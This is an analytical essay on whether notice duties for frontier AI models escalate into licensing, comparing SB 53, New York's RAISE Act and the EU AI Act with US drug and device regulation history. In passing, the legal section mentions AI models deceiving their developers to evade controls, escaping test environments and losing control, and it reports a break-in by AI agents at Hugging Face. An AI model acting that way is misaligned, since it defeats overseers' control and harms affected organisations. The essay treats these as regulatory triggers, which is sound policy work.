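# Do notification duties for frontier AI tend to escalate into licensing regimes?

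## What is a notification duty, and how does it differ from a licence?

A notification duty is a legal duty to tell a regulator something, but not to get its permission. It can apply before a product goes on sale, as pre-deployment notice, or after something has gone wrong, as incident reporting. Under a licensing regime, a company or a product needs the government's consent first, and going ahead without it is unlawful. Most of the law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, requires notification rather than a licence. California requires their developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union requires developers to tell the European Commission that such a model exists.

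Licensing was an early alternative to these duties. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also found that by June 2026 the most demanding American state bills had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Critics fear that these modest laws will become stricter, and some supporters hope they will.

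The prediction tested here is that a duty to notify the government about frontier models tends to turn into a duty to get its permission. The prediction is wrong if such duties mostly stay as legislators wrote them, or if governments that do start requiring permission would have done so even without an earlier notification duty.

### The steps from notice to licence

Several arrangements lie between a bare duty to report and a full licence, and people who argue about whether notice "becomes" licensing often have different ones in mind. The most useful thing to know about each is its default on silence, meaning what the company may legally do if the regulator says nothing before the deadline. After that, it helps to know which side bears the burden of proof and what the regulator must show to stop a release.

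| Step | Default on silence | Burden of proof | What the regulator must show to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The product is already on sale and stays there | Regulator | A breach of some other law |
| Notice at release | Release is lawful at once | Regulator | A breach of some other law, usually after the launch |
| Notice with a waiting period | Release is lawful when the period ends | Regulator | A breach of some other law, in time to prevent the launch |
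| Notice with a power to hold | Release is lawful when the period ends | Regulator to impose the hold, often the company to lift it | Whatever ground the statute sets for a hold |
| Approval | Release is unlawful | Company | Nothing at first; a refusal needs reasons that survive a court challenge |
| Licensing of the company | The business itself is unlawful | Company to enter, usually the regulator to revoke | That the company has no licence or has broken its terms |

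A waiting period gives officials time to read the file, ask questions and warn the company, but no authority to make it change its plans. If the warning doesn't persuade the company, officials have to find that authority elsewhere, for instance in consumer protection law, before the period ends.

A power to hold lets officials order that a release stop or wait, and its effect depends heavily on the grounds the statute sets for using it. A statute might require officials to prove a serious and imminent danger to a judge, or it might let them hold any product about which they have too little information. In the second case, officials need only identify missing information, and the company must then supply it. This largely shifts the burden of proof to the company, although the statute may still be called a notice law.

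A scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it requires notice or approval. If a statute provides for "approval" but lets a company proceed after ninety days without an answer, the scheme is really a notification duty that gives officials the power to hold a release. A "registration" scheme requires approval if officials can refuse to register a model and releasing it unregistered is unlawful.

Unlike product approval, a company licence applies to the firm itself, so it can cover training and internal use as well as sale, and a single suspension can take all of the firm's models off the market.

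### One model under six rules

Suppose that an invented company, Northlight, has finished a model called Heron and wants to sell access to it from Monday 1 March 2027.

If the law requires only incident reporting, Heron goes on sale that morning. On 12 April Northlight discovers that Heron has helped an intruder disable a hospital's computers, and that a patient was injured as a result. If the deadline is 15 days, the company must report the incident by 27 April. Heron stays on sale throughout, unless Northlight withdraws it or a court intervenes under another law.

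If notice is due at release, Northlight submits its test results on 1 March and starts selling the model the same day. An official who reads them on 2 March and finds the biological-weapons tests too limited can call the company, but the model is already on sale.

Under a 90-day waiting period, Northlight files on 1 March and cannot sell Heron before 31 May. An official who notices the thin tests on 20 April has almost six weeks to persuade the company to repeat them. Northlight may agree out of prudence, but if it refuses, it can still sell Heron from 31 May. If the official also had the power to hold a release, they could prevent the 31 May launch by signing an order stating the ground that the statute requires.

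If the law requires approval, Northlight again files on 1 March, and officials have 90 days to decide. If they consent on 20 April, Heron can go on sale the next day. If they refuse, it cannot go on sale. If they have not answered by 30 May, Heron stays off the market until they consent, and Northlight can only wait, complain or sue for a decision.

If a company licence covered training, Northlight would have needed it before it began to train Heron, say in September 2026. Suspending the licence on 20 April would also remove the company's older models from sale.

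A 90-day notice with a power to hold and a 90-day approval produce different outcomes only if officials are silent. This assumes that officials can object on the same grounds under both, and can end the waiting period early when they are content. Under either law, Heron goes on sale if officials are content and is blocked if they object. If they are silent, Heron launches on 31 May under notice but does not launch under approval.

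The difference between a notification duty and a licence matters more the more often officials fail to answer. If a regulator receives twenty filings a year and has the staff to examine five of them within ninety days, both laws produce the same verdicts on those five. A notification duty lets the other fifteen models go on sale unexamined, at the public's risk, while a licensing rule makes them wait, and the burden of the delay falls on developers and their customers. Thin staffing is a realistic assumption for a new AI regulator. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* on 21 September that New York's office had just found its first full-time employee, little more than three months before its law takes effect.

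The equivalence has limits. A doubtful case may come out differently in court, because an official defending a hold has to justify the order, while a company challenging a refusal usually has to show that the official acted unreasonably. A notice law also works as an approval requirement if officials can restart the ninety days each time they request more information, because the company has to wait for as long as they keep asking.

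### Formal and informal escalation

Escalation is a move from notice towards approval, and relaxation is the reverse. Escalation is formal if the law changes and informal if only practice changes.

The evidence for formal escalation is a change in a statute or regulation that either stops developers from proceeding when the regulator doesn't respond or gives the regulator a new power to hold a release. Stricter reporting requirements and higher fines are not enough. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days, and New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is three times California's, but developers need no more permission in New York than in California. A duty to undergo audits is not enough by itself either. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS lists as approved, makes outside evaluation compulsory, but this is a step towards requiring approval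 only if a developer has to wait for a satisfactory result before releasing the model.

Informal escalation is harder to establish, because the statute still lets companies release a product if the regulator doesn't respond, and one has to show that they no longer rely on this. The best evidence would be launch dates, which would show whether companies launch as soon as the waiting period ends or regularly wait for a letter from the regulator. Other signs would be officials repeatedly returning filings as incomplete, companies withdrawing products after an unofficial objection, and customers or insurers requiring the regulator's letter in their contracts. China's filing system for public AI services is an obvious candidate for this test.

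It is hard to tell from such evidence why a company acted. A company that postpones a launch after meeting officials may have found the fault itself, or may be short of computing power. A single delay therefore proves little unless the company or the regulator links it to the officials' objection. A pattern of delays across several companies is stronger evidence.

### The AI duties in December 2026

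Three bodies of law impose the main notification duties on frontier developers. One is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, already treated it as binding in January 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and the final, amended one on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley records in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 its duties do not yet bind anyone. To prepare for them, the state opened registration on 10 November, according to Chip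 Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026.

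In the table, a "large" developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: release report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; large ones add risk summaries | Before or at release | The public, on the developer's website | $1m per violation, large developers only |
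| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, an appropriate authority | As above |
| SB 53: risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | As above |
| RAISE Act: registration | Large developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in New York; renewal every two years | State AI office (DIGIT) | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees, and on top of that $1m, then $3m for later violations |
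| RAISE Act: release report | As in SB 53 | Before or at release | The public, on the developer's website | $1m, then $3m for later violations, large developers only |
| RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | As in SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | DIGIT; within 24 hours, an appropriate authority | As for the release report |
| RAISE Act: risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | DIGIT | As for the release report |
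| EU AI Act: notice of a model with systemic risk | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | The same providers, and those of smaller models that the AI Office designates | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | European AI Office | As above |

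The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories then send interim reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as Kodama and Chen explain.

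The European rules also cover more models. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models exceeded the American threshold and about fifteen more exceeded only the European one. These are outside estimates of training runs, so the true numbers may well be higher.

California's release report hardly counts as notice to a regulator. The developer must post it online by launch but need not send it to any official, so the state may learn of a new model when everybody else does. The state's incident duty is also narrow, covering only "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature limited these to four cases, in a definition New York copied: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously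 hurt, or over $1 billion in damage; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer generally need not report a model that breaks out of a test environment without injuring or deceiving anyone.

No provision of SB 53 lets an official delay or forbid a release. Under the chapter on developers, the attorney general can only sue for a civil penalty. The requirement that a large developer comply with its own published safety framework comes a little closer to a condition on release. If Northlight's framework ruled out selling a model that had failed a certain test, selling Heron after such a failure would expose the company to a fine. But Northlight wrote that rule and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law leaves remedies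 under other statutes untouched, so a court order on separate grounds remains possible.

The RAISE Act has one provision that reads like a licence. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. Like a licence, this bans an activity until the company meets a condition. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the section gives the office no ground to refuse it and does not require a reply, so a developer that files and pays may proceed. The daily penalty for not filing adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large". As Wiley reads the Act, the attorney general can also sue over a missing statement, for up to $1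 million the first time and $3 million after that.

Registration still gives New York more of a basis for licensing than California has. The office decides the form of the statement and what information it must contain, and it can add reporting and publication requirements by rule. If it began to treat statements as incomplete until it was satisfied with the answers, registration would escalate informally into something like approval, without any change in the statute. A developer could argue in court that the rulemaking section mentions reporting and publication but not conditions on release.

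Only the EU regime gives a regulator express power over whether a model may be on the market. Article 52 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, ties notice to the amount of training rather than to the launch, so the Commission can receive it months before a release. The provider does not have to wait after giving notice and may proceed if the Commission does not respond. But Article 93 allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission must initiate and justify any such measure, so the EU rules are close to notice with a power to hold. This power is more certain after a launch than before it, because words such as "withdraw" and "recall" fit a model already on sale better than one still in development.

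The United States has no comparable federal duty. CSIS notes that the June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for access before release.

### Proposals to add a power to stop

Several American proposals would move these laws closer to licensing, reversing the direction SB 53 and the RAISE Act took during drafting. CSIS records that earlier versions of both bills required outside evaluation, but the final texts did not. CSIS also judged that the "kill switch", a duty to be able to shut a model down, had lost support after Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill that contained it. That judgement was out of date within a few months. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported in September that the governor had asked experts to consider a shutoff, and their work led to a recommendation on 18 November. Under that recommendation,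 as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

None of this is law. The shutdown authority would be a power to stop models in use, and the state would have to show that there was an emergency. Compulsory testing would amount to approval if developers had to pass before release, but it would be a fuller kind of notice if they only had to undergo the tests and publish the results. The bill that follows will have to specify which applies.

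California has already enacted a permission requirement, but it applies to AI auditors rather than developers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September, requires anyone carrying out certain AI audits from 2029 to join a state registry first.

The New York proposal goes further by allowing the state to limit training. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill under which DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activity, including a model's deployment in the state, and would have state-licensed examiners assess companies' safety practices. The licence would again belong to the examiner, and a release would remain lawful until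 a court stopped it, but the limit on computing power would work as a hold on training. If the bill passed, it would be a clear case of formal escalation.

The bill's timing complicates the prediction. Its sponsors introduced it at the end of October 2026, two months before the original Act takes effect, so no developer had yet filed an incident report under the Act. Experience with New York's own notices therefore cannot have prompted the proposal. The sponsors pointed to recent incidents, and a supporter of the bill cited the July break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The first Act may still have made the proposal easier, because the new powers would go to an office that already exists.

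## How did notice for new drugs become approval?

Until 1938 a company could sell a new medicine in the United States without notifying the federal government. From 1938 it had to file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait, but it could start selling if the agency didn't object in time. Since 1962 it has needed the agency's approval. The 1962 law was clearly a formal escalation from notification to approval, since it ended a company's right to sell if the agency didn't object. It is less clear whether the filing duty led to the approval rule, or how much the new rule changed in practice.

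### From free sale to a sixty-day wait

The U.S. *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* covered adulteration, misbranding and seizure but did not require makers to file anything before sale, so officials could act only once a medicine was on the market. Even then, a lethal drug was legal if it had the strength its maker claimed and an honest label. The law professor David Cavers took part in the five-year campaign to replace this law and traced its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The group that drafted the first bill in 1933 left out licensing. Cavers thought licences would have protected consumers much better but were politically out of reach, and he doubted that the science of the day could have supported them.

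In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections, as Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its pharmacist had used diethylene glycol, a poison, as the solvent, and the company had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. According to the FDA, the product killed more than 100 people in 15 states. Inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons on the market, but as Cavers noted, their only legal ground for seizing it was that it was misnamed, because an "elixir" has to contain alcohol and this product had none.

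The Senate voted for a licensing rule before any notification duty for drugs existed. The bill it passed without debate on 5 May 1938 would have banned the sale of any drug not generally recognised as safe, unless its maker held an official finding that the drug was "not unsafe". Cavers recorded that the final Act drew on a similar House bill. Under the Act, an application took effect after 60 days unless officials issued an order against it.

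The 1938 Act, in the copy posted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), was a notice law with a strong power to hold. Officials could postpone the effective date in writing, to at most 180 days after filing. They could also refuse the application, after offering the company a hearing, on any of four grounds:

- the company had not done adequate safety tests;
- the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe;
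- the manufacturing methods could not guarantee its quality;
- officials had too little information to tell whether it was safe.

Officials could refuse an application if the evidence of safety was incomplete, so the company had to prove that its drug was safe. Once the drug was on sale, the burden shifted to officials, who could suspend the application only if they found that new evidence showed the drug to be unsafe or that the application contained a false statement.

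### How officials used the sixty days

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who joined the FDA in August 1960, described the routine in her FDA-published recollections. If reviewers had no objection within 60 days, or forgot, the drug "automatically became approved". On the fifty-ninth day of every application, someone reminded them to make sure a letter had gone out if there was any concern. Kelsey had heard of only one missed deadline.

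In the letter, officials usually told the company that its application was incomplete and listed what was missing. The 60 days then began again. The Act did not mention such letters. Their legal basis was probably the requirement for "full reports" of the safety tests, since an application without them was arguably not yet the application that the Act described. Sending a letter was much easier for officials than refusing an application, which required a hearing and an order that the company could appeal in court. Finding one gap in a file also took less work than finishing the review, which mattered in an office with about a dozen medical reviewers, some of them half-time.

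*Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, a June 1956 article by Ralph Smith, who headed the FDA's New Drug Branch and later hired Kelsey, shows the scale of the practice. Companies had filed 10,350 applications by the end of January 1956, and 7,365 had taken effect. About 1,800 were incomplete, and companies had withdrawn some 500 more, usually after officials objected that the company had not shown the drug to be safe. Together these two groups made up about 22 per cent of all applications. Most of the remainder concerned products that did not count as new drugs. Formal refusals are not among the article's main categories. The letters probably affected more than the 1,800 incomplete applications, because an application completed after a first letter would presumably count among those that took effect.

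Office custom limited this power. Kelsey recalled that reviewers had to be specific about what was wrong, and that it was "not sporting" to set a file aside and send an "incomplete" letter just as the time ran out. The Act gave companies no obvious way to enforce these customs.

### Thalidomide at the FDA

Merrell, a drug company in Cincinnati, applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the file because she was new and a sleeping pill seemed easy to review. The chemist Lee Geismar and the pharmacologist Jiro Oyama reviewed it with her and found it "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Geismar, who read German, found mistakes in the translated chemistry. Oyama pointed out that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their tolerance of large doses might be weak evidence that it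 was safe. Kelsey thought most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than studies.

Kelsey sent her first letter on 10 November 1960, just before her deadline, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. If she had missed it, Merrell could have launched the drug for the Christmas season, which it considered the best time of year for sedatives. Instead, the company sent more data, the reviewers found new gaps, and the cycle repeated.

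Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed a painful nerve condition after months on thalidomide. She asked Merrell to question its American investigators about the condition, which also made her wonder what months of exposure might do to a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, though it offered to print a warning on the label.

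On 30 November 1961 Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its own application on 8 March 1962, about eighteen months after filing it. The longest postponement the Act allowed would have ended six months after filing. The Los Angeles Times (2015) put the number of babies harmed worldwide at an estimated 10,000, in more than 40 countries.

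The FDA did not foresee the disaster. Kelsey said the objections were theoretical and rested on the lack of proof of safety, and that the news from Germany surprised her. The delay worked because evidence from patients taking the drug elsewhere arrived while the American application was still pending. If Merrell had produced good data on nerve damage by the summer of 1961, thalidomide might well have gone on sale with a warning about pregnancy.

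The hold also did not cover drugs supplied to experts for research, which the 1938 Act exempted. Merrell had used that exemption to send thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, and had told many of them they did not need to keep careful records. The FDA traced about seventeen affected children in the United States, roughly half of them born to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. An approval rule for sales would not have prevented the other cases, because Merrell had never put the drug on sale.

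### Was it approval already?

In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) presents the agency as a gatekeeper whose informal power extends well beyond its legal authority. His outline dates the emergence of American drug regulation to 1947 to 1961, before the approval law. On this view, Kelsey was applying standards the agency had already developed. Warsh (2018), a historian of the thalidomide case, notes that Carpenter and Kelsey herself both stressed the work of a team, which popular accounts of a lone heroine leave out.

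Much of the evidence supports Carpenter. Smith wrote in 1956 that when an application took effect, "permission is granted" for distribution, although the Act referred only to an application becoming effective. The agency also required more than the Act did. The Act covered only safety, but Smith explained that officials allowed a dangerous drug only if it could save or prolong life and no safer remedy worked, which means they were judging effectiveness six years before Congress required it. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, adds that in the 1950s officials began to ask for large controlled studies instead of doctors' testimonials, and to insist on seeing package inserts and marketing brochures in advance.

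Two things weaken the case. Smith and Kelsey were officials describing their own office, and the agency has an interest in looking like a gatekeeper. The FDA's official history says that the 1938 Act "mandated pre-market approval", which the Act's text did not do. More importantly, nobody in these accounts counted how many of the 7,365 successful applications had satisfied a reviewer and how many took effect only because the review period ran out. Comparing launch dates with the agency's letters would settle this. Without that comparison, only Kelsey's remark about a single missed deadline suggests that applications rarely took effect by accident.

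Carpenter's argument is therefore convincing for any drug that officials had doubts about, since it stayed off the market until they were satisfied. The argument is less convincing for effectiveness, which officials weighed mainly when a drug was dangerous. An application for a harmless pill that did nothing could still take effect after 60 days. Only part of this was informal escalation, because Congress had already written the power to refuse a drug for lack of information into the 1938 Act. Officials mostly added time, by turning a 180-day limit into an open-ended wait.

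### What the 1962 law changed

The left column shows the operative words of section 505 of the 1938 Act, and the right column shows those of the same section as amended by the U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962). "The Secretary" is the cabinet member responsible for the FDA.

| | 1938 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for sale | No sale "unless an application filed pursuant to subsection (b) is effective" | No sale "unless an approval of an application filed pursuant to subsection (b) is effective" |
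| What happens after filing | The application "shall become effective on the sixtieth day after the filing thereof", unless postponed | Within 180 days the Secretary shall "approve the application" or offer a hearing |
| Form of a refusal | An order "refusing to permit the application to become effective" | An order "refusing to approve the application" |
| Effectiveness | No requirement | Refusal if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that the drug works as claimed |

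The new law gave officials 180 days to answer but attached no consequence to missing the deadline, so a drug still waiting for an answer stayed off the market. The law also kept the four older grounds for refusal almost word for word, so the company still had to prove that its drug was safe.

The requirement to prove effectiveness was the larger change for companies. Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", carried out by qualified experts. Such experts had to be able to fairly conclude from the investigations that the drug does what its label claims. Favourable letters from doctors, which made up most of Merrell's file, were no longer enough.

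The law also applied to drugs already on the market. It treated applications that had taken effect before 1962 as approved, but gave their owners two years to produce evidence that the drugs worked, according to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. Companies that had entered the market under a notice rule therefore had to meet part of the new standard afterwards.

### Drug prices and thalidomide

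The campaign for the 1962 law began well before anyone in Congress had heard of thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee and Congressman John Blatnik had been holding hearings on the drug industry since the late 1950s. *Regulation and Drug Development*, a critical 1975 study by Wardell and Lasagna, lists the subjects of the hearings as high prices, alleged monopoly, poor advertising and weak evidence that medicines worked. A reform bill that the FDA had helped to draft was failing in Congress, according to a former FDA employee's review of Carpenter's book in Asterisk.

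In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published Morton Mintz's article about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept thalidomide off the market. Asterisk, drawing on Carpenter's research, reports that Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the story to help the bill. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and the amendments became law on 10 October. Kelsey recalled that five or six years of fighting over drug reform "suddenly melted away".

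Wardell and Lasagna, who disliked the outcome, judged that Congress would almost certainly not have legislated without thalidomide. Kelsey, who welcomed it, also thought that the news about thalidomide got the bill passed. Since they agree on this despite their opposing views of the outcome, it is fairly safe to say that thalidomide won the votes for a law whose content came largely from the hearings. The effectiveness rule, for example, answered a complaint raised there that patients were paying for medicines that did not work. Thalidomide had a clearer influence on the rules for research. After the FDA found that many of Merrell's patients had not known that the drug was experimental, Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement that patients consent, and companies now had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people.

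Neither episode showed that the 60-day default had failed. The existing law had given Kelsey enough power to keep thalidomide off the market, and Congress replaced it anyway. Critics argue that the new law would not have stopped the drug. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes the drug researchers William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who wrote that laboratories did not commonly use the rodent strain needed to reveal the damage, and that an application of ordinary size might not have included enough newborns to show it. Cato infers that the FDA would have approved thalidomide under the weaker rules before 1962. But Cato overlooks that reviewers asked about pregnancy and nerve damage, found the answers inadequate, and were still waiting when the news came. Cato is right, though, that their success depended a good deal on timing.

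The filing duty helped produce the approval law. Because Merrell had to apply to sell thalidomide, an official could refuse, a file recorded the pressure on her, and Kefauver's staff had a story to give to a newspaper. The United States might still have adopted licensing without the 1938 Act, because thalidomide would have gone on sale without review and Congress would probably have faced a disaster at home.

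### Licensing without a notice law

British experience makes that guess more plausible. When Distillers began selling thalidomide in Britain in 1958, companies had no general duty to submit new medicines to the government. After the drug was withdrawn in December 1961, ministers set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs, which started work in January 1964 under the physician Derrick Dunlop. Companies submitted their evidence voluntarily, and the committee had no legal power to stop a sale. But the industry's two main trade associations had promised that their members would not test or market a new drug against its advice. Those members therefore needed the committee's permission from the start, even though no statute required it.

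Parliament then passed the Medicines Act 1968, which made it unlawful to market a medicine without a product licence. The licensing system came into force in September 1971. Products already on sale received "licences of right", so companies could keep selling them while officials reviewed them. Britain therefore began requiring approval about nine years after the United States, without first having a statutory notice stage. Its voluntary scheme may have made licensing easier to introduce, since it had given officials and companies several years of practice. But the common cause in both countries was thalidomide, which had exposed Britain's lack of any control before the voluntary scheme existed.

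The United States had used licensing for some medicines long before 1938. In 1901 contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed thirteen children in St Louis. Congress responded in 1902 with the Biologics Control Act, which barred the interstate sale of vaccines, serums and similar products unless they came from an establishment with a federal licence. No earlier filing duty existed that could have become this licensing requirement. After 1938, licensing and the new-drug procedure operated side by side for decades. Smith noted in 1956 that licensed biological products were exempt from the new-drug procedure, as were penicillin and four other antibiotics, which needed FDA certification instead.

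These cases suggest that licensing can develop without a notice requirement first. They are weaker evidence on whether notice makes licensing more likely, because all of them involve medicines that had killed or injured children, and a legislature might have acted after such events under any earlier law.

### What approval cost

By the best-known estimate, the 1962 law greatly reduced the number of new drugs, which would be unexpected if approval had already existed in practice. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), studied new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient had not been on the market before. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years up to 1962 that predicted the number of such drugs from the recent size of the market for medicines, then used it to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced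 after 1962 under the old law. The model predicted about 40 a year, much as before. Companies actually introduced about 16 a year, and Peltzman attributed the difference to the 1962 law.

Peltzman used sales data to test whether the missing drugs were useless, in which case a fall of that size could still have been good for patients. If doctors had often been fooled by new drugs before 1962, they should have abandoned many of them after trying them, and sales of drugs introduced under the stricter law should have held up better. He found little difference, and concluded that the law had screened out few bad drugs and many good ones, with a net loss to consumers comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

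Critics disputed both steps. In a 1975 comment in the same journal, Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged the way the paper measured consumers' gains and losses. Sales are also a doubtful guide to a medicine's worth, because a doctor who sees a patient recover cannot easily tell whether the drug was responsible. This is the reason for requiring controlled trials. Others questioned whether the law had caused the fall in new drugs. Their number had peaked at the end of the 1950s and was already declining when Congress acted. Thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere, whatever the law required.

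Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate these causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The decline in Britain, where the amendments didn't apply, suggests that Peltzman blamed them for too much. The three economists concluded from the larger American decline that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug in the United States. Britain is an imperfect comparison because Dunlop's committee was reviewing medicines there from 1964, which would make the effect of American regulation look smaller than it was.

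Delay was a separate complaint. Wardell and Lasagna devoted much of their book to the "drug lag", the tendency of new medicines to reach British patients before American ones. That lag has since disappeared. Asterisk's reviewer credits fees from drug companies, introduced in 1992, which funded more staff and faster reviews. The reviewer also reports that the FDA has been the world's fastest drug regulator in recent years. The law still requires approval, so the delay, at least, came more from having too few reviewers than from the approval rule itself.

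Peltzman's figures do not refute Carpenter, because the 1962 law both ended the 60-day default and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Officials could already largely avoid the default by sending letters, but for most drugs, controlled trials of effectiveness were a new and expensive requirement. The higher standard of evidence therefore probably accounts for most of any fall that the law caused. A legislature could also have imposed that standard under a notice law, by letting officials hold a drug that lacked evidence of effectiveness.

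## How did notice for medical devices become clearance?

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976, passed fourteen years after Congress replaced notice with approval for drugs, required the FDA's approval for the riskiest new devices and ninety days' notice for the rest. Until 1990, a company that had given notice could start selling if the FDA didn't answer. Congress ended that right, so a device on the notice route now needs an order from the agency, known as clearance. By then, officials had been treating the notices as applications for years. But they had also used the notice route to keep many devices out of the stricter approval procedure, and since 1997 most low-risk devices have not needed a notice.

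### Devices before 1976

The 1938 Act covered devices but gave the FDA no authority to review them before they went on sale. The agency got around this by classifying some devices as drugs. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an Institute of Medicine review requested by the FDA, describes two cases in which courts accepted this classification, one for a nylon loop used to tie off blood vessels and the other for a disc used to test which antibiotics work against an infection. The FDA also treated contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy tests as drugs. These products therefore came to need approval even though there had been no earlier notification duty for devices.

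In 1970 a government committee led by Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, proposed a separate law for medical devices. Its September report recommended sorting devices into three classes, with stricter rules for the riskier ones, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010).

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, went on sale at about the same time. By 1975 reported harm included at least 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages, as well as many infections and perforations. Pacemaker failures and eye infections after lens implants added to the pressure on Congress. The Senate passed device bills in 1974 and 1975, the House followed in March 1976, and President Ford signed the law on 28 May. As with drugs in 1962, the main proposals predated the scandal that helped them pass.

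### What the 1976 law required

The table shows how Congress meant the three classes to work for new devices. The examples come from GAO, Congress's audit office.

| Class | Examples | Rule before sale | If the FDA did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Bedpans, tongue depressors | 90 days' notice | The company could start selling |
| II | Syringes, hearing aids | 90 days' notice, and compliance with a federal performance standard | The company could start selling |
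| III | Heart valves, pacemakers | Approval, based on evidence of safety and effectiveness | The device stayed off the market |

The notice requirement was section 510(k), and people in the industry still call the notice a "510(k)". The U.S. Congress's *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (1976) required a company to report which class its device was in and what it had done to meet any standard or approval requirement. The section did not mention safety data, call for a decision from the FDA, or set a deadline for one.

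The need for a judgement came from another part of the Act, section 513(f). A device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 fell automatically into Class III, and so needed approval, unless it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing type or the FDA moved it to a lower class. One reason for the exception for equivalent devices was that makers of existing pacemakers, for example, could keep selling them until the FDA called for applications, and it seemed unfair to make a new rival with much the same pacemaker wait. Congress did not define "substantially equivalent". A company that filed a notice was in effect claiming that its device was equivalent and so did not need approval, and the FDA used the notice to check the claim.

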